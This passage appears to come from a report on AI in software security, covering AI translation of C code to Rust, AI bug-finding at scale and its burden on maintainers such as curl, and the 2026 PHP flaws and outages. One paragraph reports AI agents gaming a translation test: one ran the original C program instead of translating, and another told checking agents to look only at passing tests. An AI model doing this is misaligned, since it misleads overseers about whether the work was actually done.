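| Schesch and Ernst | 338 TRACTOR cases of up to 6,600 lines | 325 passed hidden tests |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 interpreters of 6,000–23,000 lines | All passed the provided tests, but only 62–92% of unseen ones |
| Arvinte and Cornelius | 1 program of 112,000 lines | Compiled, but some commands crashed |

Of the 338 cases, 128 are versions of a single program for digital signatures, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Without that program, the agent passed 197 of 210 cases and C2Rust passed 204. C2Rust is therefore slightly more reliable on small programs, although its output is less safe.

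The signature program shows how much testing matters. It needs an exactly correct result, so even a simple test exposes most mistakes. All 128 versions passed when the agent tested and repaired its work, but only 36 passed when it skipped that step.

The interpreters were larger and more realistic. Rewriting each one took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to intervene one to eleven times, for about five minutes each time. For most of the interpreters, the Rust version was typically 28% to 51% slower than the C version, which some users would not accept.

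Intel's largest translation, a command-line program built on libgit2, cost about $2,500, or 2.3 cents a line. The tool checked this program only with the compiler, not with tests. The 116,000 lines of Rust contained no unsafe code, but the model had left some file functions as empty placeholders, and one comparison always gave the wrong answer. A developer with an AI assistant then spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program completed its standard benchmark, and one important command gave the same output as the original. These results did not establish that all the other commands were correct.

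### The rewrite of Bun

The best-known industrial rewrite is of Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a newer alternative to C in which programmers also manage memory themselves. Many of the bugs Sumner lists came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it.

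Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun by hand. AI agents did it in 11 days, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic makes that model and has owned Bun since December 2025.

*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (akitaonrails, 2026) describes preparation that included a porting guide, an analysis of how long each piece of memory stays in use, and a trial on three files. The agents kept changes in behaviour to a minimum. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the team could run the same million checks on both versions. Sumner said he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude correct the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

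The 11-day rewrite also avoided a common delay, because programmers had little time to add features to the old program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that people keep adding features during a rewrite, so a nine-month estimate can turn into two years.

On July 19, Willison found that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was already running the Rust version of Bun on millions of devices, though Bun's developers had not yet included it in a regular release. Such wide use is good evidence that the Rust version handles everyday tasks, but weaker evidence about how it handles unusual data from an attacker.

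Bun's developers were replacing their own software, so they could switch, fix what broke and release the new version without asking anyone else. They also had unusually good tests that did not depend on the programming language. Many old C libraries have neither advantage. Intel's researchers note that libgit2's tests may be fragmented and that C tests are generally hard to run on a Rust translation.

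### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, published by the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes using AI to rewrite open-source libraries that many products share. The goal is to move 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030. A temporary nonprofit with tens of engineers, researchers and administrators would do the work over three to five years for $100 million. The US government would pay $50–75 million of that, and technology companies would contribute much of the rest.

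The organization would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation. Bradley and Sastry suggest starting with parsers, network software and system utilities, where memory errors have done the most damage. They estimate savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each attack costs $4.8 million on average.

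The budget works out to $1 a line. Intel's largest translation cost 2.3 cents a line before repairs. At that rate, the AI bill for 100 million lines would be about $2.3 million, so translation itself looks affordable. Bradley and Sastry expect human review to be the bottleneck, and their budget is probably too small for a full review. If an engineer can review 100 lines an hour, reading all the code once would take a million hours, or about 570 person-years. Fifty people doing nothing else for five years could supply only 250 person-years, so they would have to rely on automatic checks for most of the code.

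The timetable is also slow compared with the spread of AI. Open-weight models could match today's best closed ones at hacking by mid-2027. Most of the libraries would still be in C then, because the project had yet to secure its funding in 2026, according to daily.dev. Starting with the most exposed libraries would help, since each finished translation is useful without the others.

### Errors that tests miss

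Relying on automatic checks is risky. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) ran nearly 1,000 published translations from 11 AI tools on new inputs and compared them with the original C, ignoring cases where the C language does not define what should happen. The published output of all 11 tools included faulty translations. In total, 126 translations contained 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

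The tools' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those, the check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would reveal the fault. One translation of `tail`, a utility that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when the user asked for the last three bytes, but the tool's log recorded it as passing. Another tool used a formal checker, but none of its 90 recorded passes had reached the step that compares the C and Rust results.

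Several of these tools date from 2024 or 2025 and used weaker models than today's. But the 11 also included Schesch and Ernst's 2026 agent, and 26 translations it had counted as correct were faulty. Most of these either read numbers differently from the C programs or crashed on unusual or missing text. Hassnain's tests also missed many of the bugs he planted to check how well they worked, so the translations probably have more defects than he found.

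An AI agent under pressure to pass a test may also cheat. Wang and colleagues tried to translate their largest interpreter all at once, without first removing features. On the first attempt, the translating agent ran the original C program instead of writing a real translation. On the second, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

People make mistakes in translation too. Schesch and Ernst found errors in 13 of 100 test suites that human annotators had adapted from C to Rust. AI can also write better tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview create tests for 68 small libraries. The tests exercised a median of 91% of the possible paths at decision points and cost a median of $4.20 per library. Translations that used these tests did as well as ones that used experts' tests, but none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines.

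The effect on security depends on whether the new errors are worse than the old ones. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into a JavaScript interpreter and translated it into Rust. Fourteen were gone from the Rust version, four could at most make the program fail, and two could still crash it. None of these six allowed an attacker to corrupt memory. But the translation failed 22% of the unseen tests.

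Most of those failures would annoy users rather than help attackers, so the trade may be worthwhile for an interpreter that runs code from strangers. It would be much riskier for a library that checks passwords or permissions, where a small logic error can give the wrong person access. Even a safe stop can disrupt a service. Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that stopped because an expected value was missing.

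### Maintainers and users

A translated library also needs a maintainer. Dnsmasq, a network program found in many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed several serious memory errors in 2017. A volunteer who has written C for decades may not want to learn Rust to maintain code that an AI wrote. If the maintainer declines, the Great Refactor would have to keep a separate Rust version and copy later changes into it. The organization could end up maintaining hundreds of libraries after its funding runs out.

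Cleaner translations would make it easier to find maintainers. The C version of `tail` has 1,758 lines. An earlier AI tool that started from C2Rust's output translated it into 11,663 lines of Rust with 297 raw pointers. Reboot's translation has 2,511 lines and no raw pointers. Bradley and Sastry also want to give maintainers documentation and AI tools, and to involve them from the start.

Getting users to switch is another obstacle, because a translation protects only those who use it. Switching is easiest if the Rust library works with existing programs unchanged. Some AI tools made their code safer by changing how other programs call it, so it could no longer replace the original. Linux distributions could deliver a compatible library through their normal updates, so persuading them to adopt it is a priority in the proposal. Routers whose makers have stopped issuing updates would keep running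 the C version.

Bradley and Sastry would therefore measure how many people adopt the new libraries, not only how many translations are finished. They also want the US government to favour memory-safe software in its purchasing, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to switch.

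## AI bug-finding and the backlog of fixes

Until people switch to a Rust version of a library, its maintainers have to keep fixing flaws in the old version one at a time. AI has made those flaws very easy to find. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had listed almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629. Most projects have too few people to check every possible flaw and fix the real ones.

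### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, tested whether AI can fix flaws as well as find them. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched real open-source C and Java programs for flaws and wrote patches, with no human help once the final began. Experts had planted 70 flaws, modelled on real ones, in the code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They averaged 45 minutes per patch.

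DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per successful task, but tasks included demonstrating a flaw or assessing an existing warning as well as patching. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing and AI models, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single team would have spent much less, since all seven worked on the same programs.

The organizers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they knew that the systems had missed 16. After a search of ordinary software, nobody can know how many flaws were missed. The patch count is also fairly trustworthy. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, explains that the organizers checked by hand that each patch removed the flaw properly and didn't just stop the crash and pass the tests.

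However, flaws that experts write for a contest may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest, reports that six were in C programs and 12 in Java. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the six in C. This doesn't show that the systems couldn't repair C, because six flaws is a small sample and the systems had similar success with planted flaws in both languages.

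Models have become much better at finding flaws since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they found under 20% of the flaws in the academic test CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But the contest left out much of the work maintainers do in practice, such as deciding whether a report matters, fitting the patch into a release and answering dozens of other reports the same week.

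### Project Glasswing's findings, stage by stage

While its partners worked on their own products, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, which Anthropic calls *candidates*, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects. About 530 of the reported flaws were serious, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%).

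Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and the reports were adding to a system that was already overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

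May was too early to judge the programme, but the November figures are more informative:

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (serious only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 (serious only) | 629 |

Of the November reports, 3,225 skipped the firms' checking stage and went directly to maintainers. Some projects had asked for this. The other 1,862 reports came from the firms, which had confirmed far more flaws than that. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real flaws that it had not yet had the capacity to report.

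Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported by November. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, only about 39% of those flaws would have had a known patch after more than five months. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports could raise that figure somewhat.

### Why another count found only 217 fixes

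VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker result, with 217 of 37,966 findings (0.6%) marked fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some commercial interest in the comparison, but both numbers come from Anthropic's own records.

The larger number is a poor denominator for the fix rate because it counts candidates, most of which maintainers did not know about and so could not have fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it.

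The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's dashboard, updated the same day, shows 629 patched flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two and found that the 217 are the patched flaws that the ledger also marks "fixed". Anthropic does not explain why the other 412 aren't marked "fixed".

This matters most for the trend. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period. It stood at 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck articles, had pointed out the mismatch.

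Anthropic defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of its own findings, so the ledger's duplicates, about 1,650 in all, suggest that it counted some flaws twice. In November the company lowered three of its totals for this reason. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Garrity's September article gives better evidence of that. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

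Some of the criticism is better supported. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The 94.2% of findings confirmed as real also includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainers won't fix. That figure measures how often Claude's findings were real bugs, which is a lower standard than being worth a maintainer's time.

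VulnCheck could link 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, but the figures don't show which. They also leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed privately in their own products.

### Owners who fix their own code

The partners seem to have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic does not say how many Cloudflare has fixed.

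Other vendors also issued unusually large sets of patches that spring. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 127 security fixes in a Chrome release, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. Microsoft released 167, close to its record. Vendors do not usually say which flaws AI found, so these numbers show only that vendors can release many more fixes when they need to.

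Smaller companies can do something similar with Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes how a user chooses a code repository and receives an explanation of each suspected flaw, including how to reproduce it and how confident Claude is that it is real. The tool also writes instructions for a patch, which the user can work through in Claude Code.

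Customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The comparison is rough, because no outside party has checked the flaws customers patched, and many may have been minor. But Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, so the difference can't be due to a better model.

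Anthropic thinks the main reason is that these companies own the code. A Mozilla employee who finds a flaw in Firefox can ask a colleague who knows that part of the code, and Mozilla can take both of them off other work to fix it. They don't have to write to a stranger, agree on a publication date or argue about whether the bug counts as a vulnerability.

### How the reports affected curl

Open-source maintainers have to do all of that, often with little or no pay. The best records come from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that has many billions of installations. Its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. His *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 records about ten new reports a day for several days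 that month, roughly 20 times the earlier rate.

Early AI reports often described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. After curl stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026, the reports it received were mostly accurate, but Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess. The team can quickly dismiss an invented flaw, while a plausible one takes hours or days to check.

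A report can describe a program's behaviour accurately even when that behaviour is not a vulnerability. In May, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After spending hours on them, the curl team confirmed only one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

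The team got a much larger batch on November 5. It had joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends Claude's findings to projects without a human check. One email contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on each:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
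| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report came with a proposed change that would have created the very vulnerability it described. (VulnCheck's figure of 19 rejected reports out of 34 dates from before the team had finished.)

These results help explain how Anthropic can have a true-positive rate of 94% while maintainers complain about the reports. In curl's batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability by the project's standards. Those standards had recently become stricter, and curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so another project might have confirmed more vulnerabilities.

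Most of the other bugs were ones no user had ever run into. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models try strange combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. But the curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. If it refuses to give a real one an entry in the CVE catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else may issue the entry.

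Fixing the flaws also creates more work. The mid-October curl release came six weeks after the previous one, instead of the usual eight, and was accompanied by 24 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg then had to apply 55 separate patches to three older versions that some users still run, according to his *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026. Once the fixes are public, other researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes, which leads to more reports.

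On October 26, curl started handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone could help assess and fix them. High and critical reports stay private, but they made up less than 10% of past submissions. The change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix comes out. Stenberg regrets this but sees no alternative because all the key maintainers are overloaded, like the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down in May.

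Some projects have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as especially pleased with reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can then verify the flaw immediately. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. They judged 85 good enough to report, found 11 to be real but duplicates, and rejected one.

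The number of reports may matter as much as their quality. Cornelißen's much smaller AI search had reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and he says the projects have fixed 80% of them. An average of eight reports per project is easier to handle than 45 in one email. His team also checks every finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. The 80% figure is his own, and the projects may not be comparable.

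### Sending fixes instead of reports

Sending maintainers a patch with each bug report could reduce the backlog. Many of the OSS Scanner reports to curl included one. A few of these patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often somebody had to analyse a long report and write the fix. On November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

Including a patch with a bug report can shorten only part of the maintainers' work. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, and most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it matters. Anthropic's figure of two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw suggests that repairs are harder in some other projects. For a project like curl, though, a short report with a reliable demonstration of the flaw would probably save more time than a patch.

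Checking findings is expensive even for companies that pay their engineers. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, or 400 times as much as the scan, not including any repairs.

AI could do more of the checking, for example by discarding findings it cannot reproduce. OSS Scanner also lets maintainers specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which could prevent some of the reports that curl rejected. However, the service leaves the final check to maintainers instead of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends it only for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, which excludes the projects that most need help.

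In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed. It partners with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports a further $35 million in credits for open-source security work. Credits pay for AI use, so they help with writing and testing patches but do not directly pay for a maintainer's time.

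### How long the backlog could last

More than 93,000 vulnerabilities entered the CVE catalogue between January 1 and November 9, 2026, by VulnCheck's count, a rate that would bring the year's total to about 109,000. VulnCheck could attribute only 0.5% of them to Anthropic, so vulnerabilities would still arrive in large numbers if Anthropic stopped sending reports. Many other people now run similar searches. Stenberg's list of projects facing the same load includes the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git, Python and about 25 others.

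In October, Stenberg did not expect the number of reports to fall for several months, though he thinks it will probably fall eventually. He has noticed that new findings tend to be less serious. In curl's November batch, even Claude rated 44 of the 45 flaws as low in severity. That is encouraging for curl, but thousands of less carefully examined projects may not have reached that point yet.

At their autumn pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 unfixed flaws that Anthropic had reported, even if it reported no more. Open-weight models should catch up at hacking well before then. Many of the reports describe ordinary bugs or flaws of little use to an attacker, so maintainers don't need to fix everything before that happens. But they need to identify the dangerous flaws quickly, and the volume of minor reports makes that harder.

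The number of people available to do this is not growing nearly as fast as the number of reports, and in some places it is shrinking. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, announced in October that they will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg doubts a new team will take over by then. If none does, curl may drop support for the library that summer.

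## Patching live systems in autumn 2026

Many system owners take months to install a patch after it is published, even when attackers are already using the flaw. In October 2026, owners of websites that use the programming language PHP had less than a day's warning and had to choose between going offline and risking a break-in. In November, several large services failed within a week, and US officials partly blamed companies' rush to install patches.

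### Why owners wait

Owners have good reason to be careful about patching, because a patch can break something its makers never knew about. Suppose one owner wired a small fridge between a snack machine's slots and its coin box, and sells drinks as number 11. A manufacturer's patch that blocks numbers above ten would also stop the drink sales.

Large organizations usually test a patch on a copy of their system, then install it at night or on a weekend. Many banks and shops also avoid changes during their busiest weeks. These precautions lengthen the patch gap.

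The rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw was 87 days if attackers were known to use it and 107 days otherwise, a difference of only 20 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview, and Moody's notes that patching times may have changed since.

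### How quickly attackers use published flaws

Attackers can move much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the first eight months of the year. One of its examples is a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust (reported by Greig, 2026, in *Google*). One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. An organization that took 87 days to install the patch would have spent about twelve weeks exposed to active attackers.

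Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, or about 18 a month. The count for all of 2025 was 127, or about 11 a month. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws, rather than to more attacks on flaws that vendors didn't know about. Prompt patching could have stopped many of these attacks.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers find. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while known exploited flaws, as catalogued by CISA, rose 37%. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that by late October attackers had used three of the 975 flaws fixed in Microsoft's September updates.

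VulnCheck counts more attacks. One of its directors told Reuters that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026, still only 1.4% (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Even so, a company that treats every patch as an emergency will make hundreds of hurried changes to prevent a handful of attacks, but it is hard to know in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

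The evidence is less clear on how often attackers strike before a patch exists. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) cites figures from Mandiant, Google's security company, showing that the typical time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated minus seven, meaning that the attack typically came a week before the patch. Talos reports a smaller change, with CISA listing 29% of the exploited flaws from 2026 on the day they were published, up two percentage points from 2025. This measure misses early attacks that CISA learned about later, so it probably understates how common they are.

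Rosendahl is more worried about old flaws. About a third of the exploited flaws in Talos's count date from 2025 or earlier, so many of the victims probably had months to install a patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. Two memory errors in it, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, when nobody knew a practical way to exploit it.

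Every fix the security team considered had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation now calls the delay a "structural failure".

On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif had a working exploit. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that researchers at Wiz, which also studied the flaws, credit AI with making such a difficult exploit practical. Maintainers with a long backlog often postpone flaws that nobody knows how to exploit, which looks riskier after PHP2Shell.

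The patch came out 71 days after the August reports, although it was the foundation's top security priority. That is within the customary 90-day deadline but would miss Project Zero's coming 60-day deadline. Under Anthropic's 30-day deadline, the details would have come out about six weeks before the patch, unless Anthropic had agreed to an exception.

The developers also arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patch before the public. But on October 17, four days before the public release, Amazon recorded the first known attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

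At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces the leak to a Hacker News forum post that also named the affected versions. Even this little information can be dangerous. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found another unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of it.

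Owners now knew they needed a patch but couldn't get it yet. The EU's emergency response team, CERT-EU, advised those who could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their websites. Several governments and Nintendo took sites offline, according to Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that the Dutch government and the European Patent Office were among those affected.

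At 03:02 UTC on October 21, Cloudflare began filtering out attacks on its customers' websites. The PHP project brought its release forward and published the patch at 13:40 UTC, less than 23 hours after the leak, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

Many owners then had trouble applying the patch. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that they had it. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify told Greig that the job takes an afternoon for an organization that knows where all its PHP is. But Jardim estimated that about half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive a patch from the project. That would be roughly a third of all websites.

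Large-scale attacks began soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Yet by October 30 there had been no wave of successful break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says this was because the large hosts had patched early and the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins and thinks website owners were partly lucky.

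In November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws, including one that its October fix had not fully removed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Owners who had rushed to install the first patch had to install another.

### The outages of November 12–17

According to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed on November 12, and people in more than 70 countries lost email for almost 24 hours. Microsoft gave its customers a detailed preliminary report. Hochstein (2026) collected the early explanations for that week's outages in *Incidents in the news* and found no reporting that tied this one to a security patch.

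On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the US for about four hours because a flood of connection attempts, 1,000 every four or five seconds, had overloaded its telecommunications network. Investigators suspect that a new router at a site in Arkansas caused the overload. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that workers there were replacing old copper wires with fibre-optic cables, which is maintenance but not a security patch.

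On November 16, customers of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo could not access their money. Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Patches can introduce such bugs, but early reports did not attribute this one to a patch.

On November 17, a patch for the October PHP flaws slowed down the National Security Agency's classified internal network. This was the only one of the five outages that early reports explicitly tied to a security patch. The same day, iCloud, Apple Pay and other Apple services failed after what Apple called an internal update. The company did not say whether the update fixed any security flaws.

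Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patches were at times causing short-term disruption, but that each outage had a different cause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes" and said they were not a coordinated attack. According to Hochstein, bank executives and the NSA told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. The executives know their systems better than outsiders do, but a bank also looks better if its service failed because of security work than because of neglect.

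Some experts found the official account plausible, while others wanted more evidence. As late as November 24, Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

The timing could be a coincidence. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, records about 1.1 large US outages a week. If they happened independently at that rate, a week with four or more would come about once every nine months. Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that nothing seemed to link the outages and that large ones have become rarer since about 2022. But more US services had problems on November 17 than on any other day of the year, 67 instead of the usual 16, and Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage.

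The officials drew a broader conclusion than the stated causes support. One security patch disrupted an important network, and at least two of the other outages followed some other kind of change to a working system.

### Choosing between an outage and a break-in

Even if patches caused only one of these outages, they could cause more as the number of patches grows. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

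Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 70%. The number of fixes Microsoft releases each month has grown by about that much since the spring. Companies install them in bundles, so the real risk probably grows more slowly, but a larger bundle also changes more things at once.

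Delaying a patch to test it also gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Suppose an outage would cost a company $1 million and a break-in $20 million. If a week of testing lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%, it saves $40,000 on average. The wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.2%.

The chance was presumably much lower than that for most of the flaws Microsoft fixed in September, but it may well have been higher for PHP on a public website in late October. The company should therefore install a few patches immediately and take its time over most others. A single deadline for all patches would be too slow for PHP and needlessly risky for much of the rest.

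### Making fast patches safer

Companies can reduce the risk of a fast patch with a *staged rollout*, installing it on perhaps 1% of their machines and watching for problems before continuing with the rest. A bad patch then breaks 1% of the machines instead of all of them, but the others stay exposed to the flaw it fixes for a few more hours. This works best when the machines don't depend on each other. The FAA's trouble apparently began at one or two sites but stopped flights nationwide.

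Automatic *rollback* restores the previous version of a program if errors increase after a patch. It shortens outages, but it also brings back the flaw the patch fixed, and it can't always repair data, such as inconsistent records. Hochstein reports that Workday, which runs payroll software for other companies, was left with such records when its backup systems wrote to its live databases by mistake during the November outages.

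Better tests would shorten the wait. AI can already write tests for small libraries at a few dollars each, as Intel found when it translated C code into Rust. But the manufacturer's tests would not cover the fridge on the snack machine, because only the owner knows it is there. So each organization needs tests for its own combination of programs, and a realistic copy of its system to run them on.

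Temporary protection can give owners time to run those tests. Cloudflare's filters were working more than ten hours before the PHP patch came out, and customers did not have to change their servers. Dontje recommends such measures, although Cisco sells one. A filter blocks only the attacks its makers anticipate, so owners still have to install the patch.

Emergency work also takes a lot of skilled people's time. The PHP Foundation had several people working full time on the two flaws, eventually through weekends and around the clock. Talos had to put more resources into preparing protections for Microsoft's flaws on time. Large companies can pay for test systems and night shifts, but a small organization may have no one who remembers that its old website runs PHP.

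Website owners who can't patch in time can go offline for a day, as many did in October, but operators of power grids and water plants rarely can.

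## Power, water and other industrial control systems

Power grids and water plants often get patches late, and sometimes never. *Launched* (2026), from the industrial security vendor Dragos, reports that 25% of 2025 advisories about flaws in industrial equipment offered neither a patch nor any other protection. Utilities therefore depend more than most owners on hardening that works even if the flaws remain. They can take controllers off the internet, for example, or install pumps too small to deliver a dangerous dose of a chemical.

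### What a control system does

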